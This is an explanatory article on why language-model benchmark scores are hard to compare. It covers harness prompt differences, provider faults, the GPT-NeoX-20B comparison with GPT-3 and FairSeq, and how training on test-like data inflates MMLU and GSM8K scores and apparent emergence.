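| Library | Instructions to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's harness | Think step by step | None | 0 for models reached over the internet |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, then give the letter on the last line in a fixed form | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
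| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Give the letter on the last line in a fixed form | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The harness also has other versions of the task, so even its name does not identify a single prompt.

Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions and an accuracy of about 77%, the standard error of a single run is about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the same set-up. It concludes that the prompt usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks like this one, though it mattered more for earlier models.

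The company that runs the model can have a larger effect on the score. Many companies run the same open-weight models, and Epoch AI found that GPQA-Diamond scores varied between them for every model it tested. Some returned empty or incomplete responses, and some had lower length limits than they advertised. One service did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after several retries, which lowered some scores. It would not normally do this for published results, but a tester who did so without checking the logs could mistake a fault in the service for a weakness in the model.

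## GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-3 and FairSeq: a comparison with many differences

In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a base model with 20 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Its developers used the harness to compare it with other models. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, reported that it gained "far more" from five solved examples than GPT-3 and FairSeq models of similar size, and suggested that the training data might be the reason. Meta built the FairSeq models to match GPT-3's sizes and general design.

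Using one program to give every model the same questions makes a comparison fairer, but the GPT-3 part of this claim did not come from one program. The models also differed in much more than their training data.

### The five-shot gains

Black and colleagues tested the models on language and science tasks, simple arithmetic, competition mathematics and MMLU. They also tested GPT-J-6B, an earlier EleutherAI model with 6 billion parameters and almost the same design as GPT-NeoX-20B. The first row of this table gives the average gains they reported, in percentage points. The other rows are simple averages calculated from their tables. WSC tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to.

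| Change from zero-shot to five-shot | GPT-J-6B | GPT-NeoX-20B | FairSeq 6.7B | FairSeq 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported average | +5.3 | +6.0 | +0.5 | +1.8 |
| 15 language and science tasks | +1.1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| The same without LAMBADA and WSC | +1.5 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| 10 arithmetic tasks | +23.8 | +24.1 | +0.5 | +1.2 |

Black and colleagues describe the difference in average gains as statistically significant and robust to changes in the prompts. But most of it comes from a few kinds of task. On two-digit addition, GPT-NeoX-20B rose from 57.0% to 99.2%, while FairSeq 13B rose from 2.0% to 5.1%. On LAMBADA, five examples lowered FairSeq 13B's score by 19 points and GPT-NeoX-20B's by only 2. On the other 13 language and science tasks, all four models gained between 0.8 and 1.5 points on average. GPT-NeoX-20B also gained about 4 points on MMLU.

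The evidence about GPT-3 is much more limited. Black and colleagues could not afford to run OpenAI's models with five examples, so they tested them only zero-shot. For five-shot MMLU, they took GPT-3's scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark. If the usual guesses about model sizes are right, none of the GPT-3 models they could access had close to 20 billion parameters.

### What differed between the models

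EleutherAI's Pile contains over 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, court opinions, patents, books, film subtitles, chat logs, emails, program code and a dataset of mathematics problems. EleutherAI repeated some sources to give them more weight and did not remove duplicates. It trained GPT-NeoX-20B for more than one pass over the whole collection.

Meta's corpus was narrower, combining six English sources of books, Wikipedia, news and other web pages (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, 2021). It totaled 112 billion tokens, and the models trained on 300 billion, so training used each text between two and three times on average.

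| | GPT-NeoX-20B | FairSeq 13B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 20 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
| Training tokens | 472 billion | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Corpus | The Pile | Books, Wikipedia, news and other web pages | Web pages, books and Wikipedia |
| Tokenizer | New, built from the Pile | GPT-2's | GPT-2's |
| How the model encodes token order | Rotary | Sinusoidal | Learned |
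| Undisclosed | Nothing in this table | The assembled training text | The training text, and which model OpenAI's interface was running |

The GPT-3 column describes the model in OpenAI's 2020 paper. The harness could access OpenAI's models only through the company's API, which listed Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci without their sizes or any indication of whether OpenAI had changed them since the paper.

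Black and colleagues wrote that, in comparisons with GPT-3, "the training data is almost certainly the biggest known unknown factor". They also took most of their training settings from GPT-3 because they could not afford to search for better ones, and they thought those settings were almost certainly not the best for their model.

### Training compute

The differences in size and training length combine into one number, training compute, which is the count of arithmetic operations that pretraining takes. The usual estimate is:

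```
C = 6 × N × D
```

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Black and colleagues trained GPT-NeoX-20B for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or about 472 billion tokens in total. According to Brown and colleagues, every GPT-3 model was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Meta copied that number for its FairSeq models.

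| Model | N (billions) | D (billions) | C (10²² operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSeq 6.7B, GPT-3 6.7B | 6.7 | 300 | 1.2 |
| FairSeq 13B, GPT-3 13B | 13 | 300 | 2.3 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 | 472 | 5.7 |
| GPT-3 175B | 175 | 300 | 31.5 |

GPT-NeoX-20B had about 2.4 times the training compute of FairSeq 13B, the largest FairSeq model in the comparison. It scored higher than FairSeq 13B on 22 of 32 evaluations, lower on 4 and within the margin of error on 6. One would expect some lead from the extra compute, whatever the training corpus.

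Published compute figures are not always comparable either. Artetxe and colleagues give 3.3 × 10²² operations for their 13B model, 40% more than the formula gives, because they include calculations that the hardware repeated to save memory and some smaller terms. Dividing the table's 5.7 × 10²² by this figure would give a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2.4. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, keep the two counts separate and use 6ND for the operations that actually train the model.

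### Inferring the sizes of OpenAI's models

Nobody outside OpenAI could do this calculation for Curie or Davinci without first guessing their sizes. EleutherAI guessed them by running the four models through the harness on several benchmarks and looking for the closest match among the GPT-3 models in the 2020 paper, whose sizes OpenAI had published. The figures below give accuracy in per cent for two of the benchmarks.

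| Model on OpenAI's interface | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Closest model in the paper | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 43.4 | 51.6 | 350 million | 43.6 | 54.3 |
| Babbage | 54.5 | 62.4 | 1.3 billion | 54.7 | 63.6 |
| Curie | 68.5 | 68.5 | 6.7 billion | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| Davinci | 78.1 | 74.8 | 175 billion | 78.9 | 76.2 |

The matches are close, and EleutherAI called them "pretty suggestive" but not "ironclad". Inferring a model's size from its score assumes that OpenAI trained the models offered through its interface in the same way as those in the paper. However, EleutherAI thought OpenAI was probably still tuning the models on its interface. The inference also assumes that the harness reproduced OpenAI's tests well enough.

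Meta's results show how much the first assumption matters. FairSeq 1.3B scored 58.4% on HellaSwag, compared with 54.7% for the GPT-3 model of the same size. Babbage scored 55.1% in Meta's test. Someone estimating Babbage's size from the FairSeq models would therefore conclude that it had fewer than 1.3 billion parameters.

Artetxe and colleagues matched the models to the same sizes with their own code, which supports EleutherAI's measurements but relies on the same assumption about training. Le Scao and colleagues also adopted these sizes but warned that nobody could confirm them. Babbage scored almost 2 points higher on average than their own 1.3-billion-parameter model, which they had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They thought the training data was the most likely reason but could not check. If Babbage was larger than they assumed, or if OpenAI had tuned it further, the data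 might explain little of the difference.

### Can the Pile take the credit?

The evidence that training on the Pile may explain GPT-NeoX-20B's five-shot gain comes from GPT-J-6B, which was trained on the same corpus and also gained over 5 points from five examples. Neither FairSeq model gained nearly as much. Black and colleagues offered the shared data as a hypothesis, but elsewhere in the paper they wrote that they had no particular explanation.

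GPT-J-6B is smaller than both FairSeq models, so size alone cannot explain its larger gain. It also has a different tokenizer from GPT-NeoX-20B, so the new tokenizer was not essential to a larger gain.

But besides being trained on the Pile, the two EleutherAI models both use rotary position encoding and run the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, whereas GPT-3 runs them one after the other. With two models on each side, we cannot separate the effect of these design choices from that of the data.

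The arithmetic results are the best evidence that the training data mattered. The Pile contains many worked equations, and Meta's sources probably contain far fewer. Black and colleagues thought this difference was the likely reason for their models' lead in arithmetic. But they cautioned against concluding that the Pile teaches a model to calculate in general, because another group had found that GPT-J did much better on equations that were common in the Pile. The five examples may only have helped the EleutherAI models use a skill they already had. FairSeq 13B may have gained little from the examples because it lacked that skill.

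The LAMBADA results also raise the possibility that the harness's prompts did not suit the FairSeq models. Meta separated documents with empty lines during training. The harness also puts an empty line between solved examples, so a FairSeq model may have treated each example as the end of an unrelated document. Artetxe and colleagues used a single line break between examples in their own few-shot tests. The empty lines could explain why five examples lowered the FairSeq models' LAMBADA scores so much, but Black and colleagues did not test this.

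In Meta's tests, examples helped the FairSeq models about as much as they helped GPT-3. On average over three benchmarks, the 6.7B FairSeq model gained 3.6 points and the 13B model 3.9, while GPT-3 models of the same sizes gained 3.7 and 3.6. The benchmarks were favourable because Meta chose tasks on which examples had helped GPT-3. Meta also used 50 to 100 examples where they fitted, and averaged 25 runs with different examples. On OpenBookQA, FairSeq 13B gained 4.1 points in Meta's tests but lost 0.6 in the harness. Meta also used a different scoring rule for this benchmark, so the separator is only one of several possible causes of the difference.

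Le Scao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the corpus by training three models that differed only in their training text. Each had the same design, 1.3 billion parameters and 112 billion training tokens. On 27 zero-shot harness tasks, the model trained on the Pile averaged 42.79%, practically equal to the 42.77% of the model trained on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The model trained on OSCAR, another web collection, averaged lower, at 41.72%.

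Other choices mattered as much in the same series of experiments. With OSCAR as the training text, switching only the position encoding from rotary to ALiBi, which makes distant tokens count for less, raised the average from 41.46% to 43.70%. Training on the Pile for 300 billion tokens instead of 112 billion added 0.7 points. GPT-Neo, an older EleutherAI model, scored 0.5 points below the longer-trained model, although both had the same size, corpus and number of tokens.

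This experiment did not include five-shot tests, so it cannot settle the question about gains from examples. Le Scao and colleagues relied on zero-shot scores because these correlated with few-shot scores at 0.93 across the GPT-3 models. That correlation describes one family of models trained on the same data. Two families could each show this correlation and still differ in how much they gain from examples.

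Several experiments could separate the explanations.

| Possible reason for the larger gain | A test |
|---|---|
| The Pile as a whole | Train one design on the Pile and on Meta's corpus for the same number of tokens, then test both with zero and five examples |
| Arithmetic in the Pile | Retrain without the mathematical sources, or compare sums that are common in the Pile with rare ones |
| Question-and-answer pages in the Pile | Retrain with the same pages rewritten as ordinary prose |
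| Position encoding or layer design | Train both designs on the same text |
| Empty lines between examples | Retest the existing FairSeq models with single line breaks |

The question-and-answer explanation is based on a data source that Black and colleagues single out. EleutherAI had converted pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, into a regular layout of questions followed by answers. A prompt of solved questions might therefore resemble text the model was trained on. The training data may also contain test questions, and the GPT-J page on Hugging Face warns of this for both the Pile and GPT-3's data.

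The Pile probably explains much of the gain in arithmetic. The evidence does not show that training on the Pile makes models better at learning from examples in general, since the gains on most language and science tasks were about the same for both families.

### The same model in another format

The scoring format could also have changed the conclusions about GPT-NeoX-20B. In Hugging Face's 2023 comparison, the model scored 33.3% on five-shot MMLU with the harness's old scoring but 26.2%, close to chance, with the benchmark's original code.

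Black and colleagues described the GPT-NeoX and FairSeq models as "dominant" over GPT-3 on five-shot MMLU. But GPT-3's scores came from the benchmark's creators, who scored the answer letters, while GPT-NeoX-20B's came from the harness, which at the time probably scored the answer texts. When GPT-NeoX-20B is scored on letters, most of its lead over random guessing disappears. At least part of its lead over the smaller GPT-3 models may therefore come from this difference in scoring.

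Black and colleagues also reported that GPT-3 was the only model that did not improve on MMLU when given examples. However, GPT-3's zero-shot score came from the harness and its five-shot score from another program, so the change in its score reflects both the added examples and the different format.

It is also odd that GPT-NeoX-20B, a strong few-shot learner, scores close to chance on lettered multiple-choice questions even after seeing five examples with the correct letter. Whatever helped it with arithmetic did not help it learn to answer with letters. A large gain from five examples in one format therefore does not guarantee a gain in another.

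The starkest contrast is on ARC-Easy, where Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% in the letter format. The cloze score is almost the same as the 72.3% in the 2022 paper, where the model beat FairSeq 13B by 4 points. When Biderman and colleagues read the model's letter-format output, they found that it was not following the task or answering in the expected form.

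Several of them had helped build both GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pile, so they were describing their own work when they warned that, with lettered prompts, "we very plausibly could have concluded that our dataset was garbage". They avoided this mistake because the cloze format happened to be the convention for ARC.

### Same code is not same training

Running every model through the same code removes some errors. In its announcement of GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI (2022) listed GPT-J-6B at 36.5% on HellaSwag, 17 points behind the new model. In the paper, GPT-J-6B scored 51.8%, less than 2 points behind. GPT-NeoX-20B's score was 53.5% both times, so the change came from how GPT-J-6B was measured or recorded. Meta's figure for FairSeq 13B on HellaSwag is 73.7%, because Meta divided by the number of tokens, while the harness score in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper is 55.4%. A reader who compared one model's score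 from Meta's paper with another's from the GPT-NeoX-20B paper would get the difference badly wrong.

Using the same harness version, task file and metric would prevent both problems, but it would not make the models' training more alike. GPT-NeoX-20B has more parameters than FairSeq 13B, was trained on more tokens and different text, and uses a different tokenizer and position encoding.

The many differences between the models hardly mattered to someone who only needed a model to add two-digit numbers from five examples, since GPT-NeoX-20B was clearly better at that than FairSeq 13B. But a team deciding what text to collect for its next model needed to compare models that differed only in their training text. Later comparisons have the same problem. When EleutherAI's Pythia models are compared with Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, one suspected confounder is how much each model was trained on tasks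 like those in the test.

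## How training on the test task changes scores

A model can get better at a benchmark without seeing any of its questions. If its training text contains thousands of other multiple-choice questions, it learns to answer with letters and scores higher on MMLU, even if it has learned no more law or biology. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task", a term that covers any use of knowledge about a test's kind of task when training a model. They distinguish it from contamination, where the test questions themselves get into the training data, and don't regard it as cheating.

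### How the practice gets into pretraining

The most direct way to train a model on the test task is to add instruction data, which pairs requests with good responses, to the pretraining text. The developers of Qwen 1.5, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo did this, while those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering.

A less visible way to train on the test task is to choose the training mix by benchmark results, as the Gemma and Llama 3 teams did. Suppose a developer trains small models on ten mixes of web pages and keeps the mix whose model scores best on MMLU. If pages of quiz questions raise that score, the chosen mix will probably contain more of them, although nobody set out to add quizzes.

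Developers have good reasons to train models on the test task, since people mostly use language models to answer questions and follow instructions. But models receive different amounts of this training, which confounds comparisons of their scores.

### 56 models before and after the same fine-tuning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, through the harness using the settings of the first Open LLM Leaderboard. The newest models dated from June 2024. The researchers split the models by date at November 2023 because developers began to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining around then.

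To compare old and new models at equal training compute, they fitted this formula to the scores on each benchmark:

```
A = α × max(0, log C - c) + θ × N + r + ε
```

A is accuracy and C is training compute. The term r is the accuracy of guessing, which is 0.25 for MMLU. The threshold c is the (logarithmic) amount of compute below which models score no better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises as compute increases past c. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is the variation the formula doesn't explain. The main term of interest is θ, which is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same compute.

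In a made-up example where c is 22, α is 0.15 and logarithms are base 10, an older model trained with 10²³ operations has an expected MMLU accuracy of 0.25 + 0.15, or 40%. If θ is 0.07, a newer model trained with the same compute has an expected accuracy of 47%.

The fitted lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, both statistically significant. The standard errors were clustered by model family because models from one family share much of their data and design.

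Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then adjusted the comparison by fine-tuning every model on the same data and testing it again. For MMLU they used the benchmark's own auxiliary training set, about 100,000 questions taken from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model went through each dataset three times. Even for a small model such as Pythia, with 300 billion pretraining tokens, this added only about 0.03% to the token count for MMLU and 0.2% for GSM8K.

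After this fine-tuning, the difference between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and some rose from chance accuracy to well above it, as one would expect if the newer models had already received most of this kind of training. The fine-tuning also moved models by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one model by 16.

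The same pattern appeared among 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Before the fine-tuning, the newer models scored 6.3 points higher on MMLU and 15.4 points higher on GSM8K. Afterwards, the differences were 0.1 and 2.7 points.

### Recreating the gap

If newer models lead because they were trained on the test task, then training older models on it should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took the older models with at least 7 × 10²¹ operations of training compute and fine-tuned a copy of each with one pass through the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. That is slightly more than the lead of the newer models, which makes sense because every copy had been trained on the test task and some of the newer models may not have been. Further fine-tuning of both the copies and the originals cut the difference to 0.6 points on each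 benchmark.

They also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and accuracy. It was right 64.6% of the time with MMLU scores and 73.9% with GSM8K scores. After the older models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, it was right 52.2% and 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. This is a rough test because it includes only 56 models, but its results agree with those of the other tests.

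The most informative test keeps the questions and changes their format. The leaderboard scored ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the cloze format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran both benchmarks that way and again with lettered options. They ran MMLU with lettered options and again in the cloze format. The table shows the difference in points between newer and older models at equal compute. No difference below 2 points was significant, and the table gives only the size of those differences, not which group scored higher.

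| Benchmark | Cloze | Letter | Letter, after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | about 7 | 0.5 |

Newer models beat older ones on ARC only when the prompt listed the options. If they had known more science or memorised ARC questions, we would expect at least some lead in the cloze format too, where the options are not listed. The fine-tuning data for all three rows was the MMLU auxiliary set, so it needed to resemble ARC or HellaSwag only in form, not in subject.

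The cloze evidence has a weakness, though, because the cloze format shrinks differences between strong models. In Alzahrani and colleagues' MMLU tests, it shrank them to less than a third of their size. A real difference in knowledge that produces a gap of 7 points when models answer with letters might therefore produce a gap of only about 2 in cloze, which would be easy to miss. The fine-tuning results don't have this problem, because the fine-tuned models still answered with letters and their scores varied widely.

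### Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5

The same adjustment changes comparisons between model families. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on the Pile, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think contains little material like the tests. They assume that Llama 2's web data contains somewhat more. Qwen 1.5's developers included instruction data in pretraining.

As released, Qwen 1.5 looked like the best family on both benchmarks at any given amount of compute. Every Pythia model, even the largest, with 12 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing, so it was unclear whether larger Pythia models were better than smaller ones. After the fine-tuning, all three families scored nearly the same for a given amount of compute, and larger Pythia models did better than smaller ones. A researcher who had used the original scores to compare the Pile with Qwen's data would have been comparing how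 much the models had trained for the test tasks, much like someone judging GPT-NeoX-20B by its letter-format scores.

The adjustment also shrinks measured progress over time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy reached at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all models, and measured the area between the two curves. After the adjustment, that area was about six times smaller on MMLU and five times smaller on GSM8K.

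Some of the remaining progress is in the compute needed to run a model. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B. Their training compute was similar because Meta trained the smaller model on 15 trillion tokens and the larger on 2 trillion. Training the smaller model was no more efficient per operation, but running it takes far less compute.

### Emergence as an effect of practice

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it but it appears fairly suddenly in larger ones. Performance on MMLU and performance on GSM8K were two of the standard examples. In the formula above, the threshold c is the point where the ability appears.

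Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted the threshold again at several points during the fine-tuning of the older models.

| MMLU practice examples | Compute at which scores leave chance | Fit of a straight line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

Without training on the test task, scores began to rise at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After training on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at about the scale of Pythia 410M, with less than a twentieth of the compute. The last column shows how much of the variation in accuracy a straight line against log compute explains. On GSM8K, training on 320,000 examples lowered the compute at which scores began to rise from 2.2 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²¹ operations.

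Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier argued that emergence comes from the metric, because accuracy can make steady progress look like a jump. They suggested measures such as the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag with lettered questions, and performance still rose sharply. In the cloze format, even accuracy rose smoothly.

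So on these benchmarks, much of what looked like a sudden gain in knowledge was probably a gain in skill with the format. A model without special practice may also acquire that skill fairly abruptly, as OLMo-7B-0424 did partway through training. Other question formats can take even longer to learn. Elhelo and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B could not reliably judge whether a simple factual statement was true until the final, long-context stage of pretraining.

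For developers who want to follow a model during training, *Fine-Tune on the Format* (Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin, 2025) proposed fine-tuning each intermediate version on separate multiple-choice questions before scoring its answer letters. This improved the models' handling of multiple choice on all but one of the test datasets.

### What the fine-tuning might hide

The fine-tuning used for the adjustment might itself damage newer models or shrink real differences between models. At the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, it lowered the scores of Qwen 2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and two OLMo models, all in the newer group, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a lower rate for these. They also tried five learning rates on MMLU and gave each newer model its best one, while the older models kept their original settings. This moved the newer models from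 half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead, but the difference was still not significant.

Models continued to differ after the fine-tuning. Accuracy still rose steeply with compute, and the formula explained 99% of the variation on MMLU. *It's All Training* (2026) gives another example. Two models with 600 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs, could not produce valid multiple-choice answers. After training on about 40,000 questions from the MMLU auxiliary set and 100,000 conversations, they could, but they remained 16 to 17 points behind a model of the same design trained on SYNTH, a synthetic dataset. SYNTH consists largely of queries and answers, so part of that lead may still come from practising on them throughout pretraining. The SYNTH model also led by 11 to 14 points on open-ended tasks.

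It is harder to say what the adjustment removes on GSM8K. Learning to answer with a letter doesn't teach a model any biology, but training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach it mathematics. A modest amount of extra training let older models close the gap, but that doesn't show they could already do the arithmetic and only lacked the right form. The 19-point lead was real for someone who uses a base model as released, but the adjusted scores are a better guide for someone who plans to fine-tune it on similar problems.

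Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran five benchmarks from the second Open LLM Leaderboard on the models they had already fine-tuned, and some gaps did not close.

| Benchmark | Lead of newer models | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

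The remaining leads on MMLU-Pro and MATH were significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice data matched these tests poorly. Most of its questions had four options and MMLU-Pro has up to ten, so the models had little practice with letters after D. When they randomly removed wrong answers to leave four options, the fine-tuning cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was not significant. This supports their explanation for MMLU-Pro. They attribute the lead on MATH to unfamiliar equation formatting but did not run a similar test, so newer models may instead be somewhat better at hard mathematics.

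### The cutoff and the causal claim

November 2023 is a rough cutoff, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried other dates. They also grouped models by language instead of date, comparing those trained mainly on English with those trained on English and Chinese.

| How the models were split | MMLU gap | GSM8K gap | MMLU, adjusted | GSM8K, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
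| November 2023 | 7.3 | 19.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| January 2024 | 5.6 | 14.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| English or English and Chinese | 9.2 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The exact month doesn't matter. As the language split shows, release date is only a proxy for how much a model was trained on the test task. Nobody measured that amount, and most developers don't publish enough about their data for anyone to do so.

To estimate how much of the newer models' lead comes from practice on the test task, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that a model's release date affects its compute, its amount of practice and perhaps its accuracy in other ways, and that compute can also affect practice. They also assume that fine-tuning brings every model to the same level of practice, so they attribute the part of the lead that disappears after fine-tuning to practice and the rest to other causes. By this method, practice accounted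 for 7.1 points of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. Other causes accounted for −0.4 and 0.0 points, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. The GSM8K estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a real improvement of up to about 6 points.

One of the two assumptions behind this reading is that, after enough fine-tuning, it no longer matters how much a model had already been trained on the test task. The evidence offered is that older models caught up with newer ones, but this is partly circular, because the assumption is needed to interpret that same result. The further fine-tuning of the copied models is better evidence, because the researchers knew which models had been trained more on the task.

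The other assumption is that practice after pretraining has the same effect as practice during it. The similarity between newer models and fine-tuned older ones supports this for models up to mid-2024, but later work gives some reason to doubt it. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) varied the amount, diversity and complexity of reasoning examples in both pretraining and fine-tuning. It showed that moving the same examples to a later stage could not fully recover the benefit of seeing them early, according to *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). If so, equal fine-tuning may leave a recent model with an advantage that older models can't make up. Whether that advantage counts as practice or ability depends partly on how the terms are defined.

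### Independent support and criticism

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, accept the main argument but point out that the adjusted scores depend on the practice data. They fine-tuned one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. They also note that MMLU's auxiliary set consists largely of reading comprehension, while MMLU tests knowledge, and that many benchmarks have no training set.

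One alternative uses the benchmark's questions without the answers. The model first trains on a single solved problem to learn the format. It then attempts each of the other problems many times and gets a reward when an attempt matches its most common answer to that problem. The choice of solved problem changed MATH500 scores by less than 1%.

Wang and Heckel applied this procedure to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions of it that other groups had trained further on reasoning. Those versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points in their developers' published figures. After all the models, including the base model, had gone through the procedure, the lead almost disappeared, though models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much stronger R1 stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported gain came from familiarity with the task.

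That may be too strong, because their procedure itself trains the model on mathematics problems. They trained on half of MATH500 and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half, so memorised answers can't explain the result, but the base model may have got better at mathematics during training. A larger study of equal preparation, by some of the same researchers as the 2025 work, covers many more benchmarks.

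### Exam-style data since 2025

All 56 models date from 2024 or earlier. Since then, it has become normal to train base models on test-like data, usually during midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining run that uses a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN in the midtraining collection for OLMo 2. FLAN is a set of instruction data made by putting benchmark questions into templates.

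*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the developers' choices for the next version in unusual detail. Of the 100 billion midtraining tokens, about 14 billion were synthetic questions and answers, 8 billion were examples of written-out reasoning and 6 billion were instruction data. To decide whether to use a dataset, the developers typically trained a model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared its benchmark scores with those of a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They considered 25 mathematics sources this way and kept five.

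The developers wanted more varied multiple-choice questions, so they had a language model write them in seven formats from discussions on academic Reddit forums. In the trial run, adding these questions raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 and the ARC score from 78.1 to 80.7, while the average on questions that require a written answer fell from 53.4 to 52.5. If the discussions had mainly added knowledge, written answers should have improved too, so much of the gain was probably skill at multiple choice. The effects were larger in mathematics. A trial with 5 billion tokens of synthetic problems, which the team had originally designed to improve GSM8K results, raised the model's GSM8K score by 38 points from its level before the trial.

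Leaving out both the instruction data and the written-out reasoning lowered the average over the whole suite from 50.7 to 48.8, and scores fell in every group of tasks. The benefit therefore extends beyond multiple choice, and test practice does not explain all of it.

The format of such data can affect scores more than its content. When the developers trained on instruction data that included special markers for chat messages, the model began to produce those markers in its answers and scored 0 on GSM8K. When they trained on the same data without the markers, it scored 49.4. The first model could evidently still do much of the arithmetic, but the scoring program couldn't read its answers.

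*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared four midtraining mixes for Steerling-8B and chose the only one that improved every benchmark. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model whose three midtraining stages all contain question-answer, reasoning and instruction data. *PRISM* (2026) found that results depend heavily on the composition of the mix. Even small amounts may matter, since *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites evidence that about 1% of instruction data greatly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later.

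Comparisons of old and new base models are therefore even more biased than in 2024. Two models from 2026 have probably both been trained on the test task, but in different amounts and with different formats, so it is hard to guess which one the comparison favours.

Training every model in an experiment on the same task data avoids this problem. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) trained all its models on the same 568,000 examples, including MMLU's auxiliary set and GSM8K's training problems, before comparing their designs. That comparison is fair in this respect, but it would be unfair to compare one of these models' MMLU scores with that of an outside model that had no such training.

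### Inherited practice

A developer who starts from someone else's weights can also inherit practice without adding any. In *Beyond IceBERT*, Einarsson (2026) trained Icelandic encoders, models that read a whole text and label it instead of continuing it. Some started from random weights and others from Ettin, a family of English encoders with the same shapes. Einarsson trained both kinds on the same Icelandic text and then fine-tuned each on the task to be tested, without using EleutherAI's harness.

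One of the tests was an Icelandic translation of WinoGrande. The model has to pick which of two things a sentence refers to, so guessing gives 50%. The largest model trained from scratch, with 1 billion parameters, scored 59.2%, and the version that started from Ettin scored 78.7%. At 378 million parameters, the scores were 48.9% and 67.9%.

Einarsson traced the likely reason to Ettin's training data, which included FLAN. FLAN contains 30,000 English WinoGrande training questions with their answers. The Icelandic models probably inherited some skill at the English task, which carried over to the translation. Einarsson printed the two high scores but left them out of the ranking.

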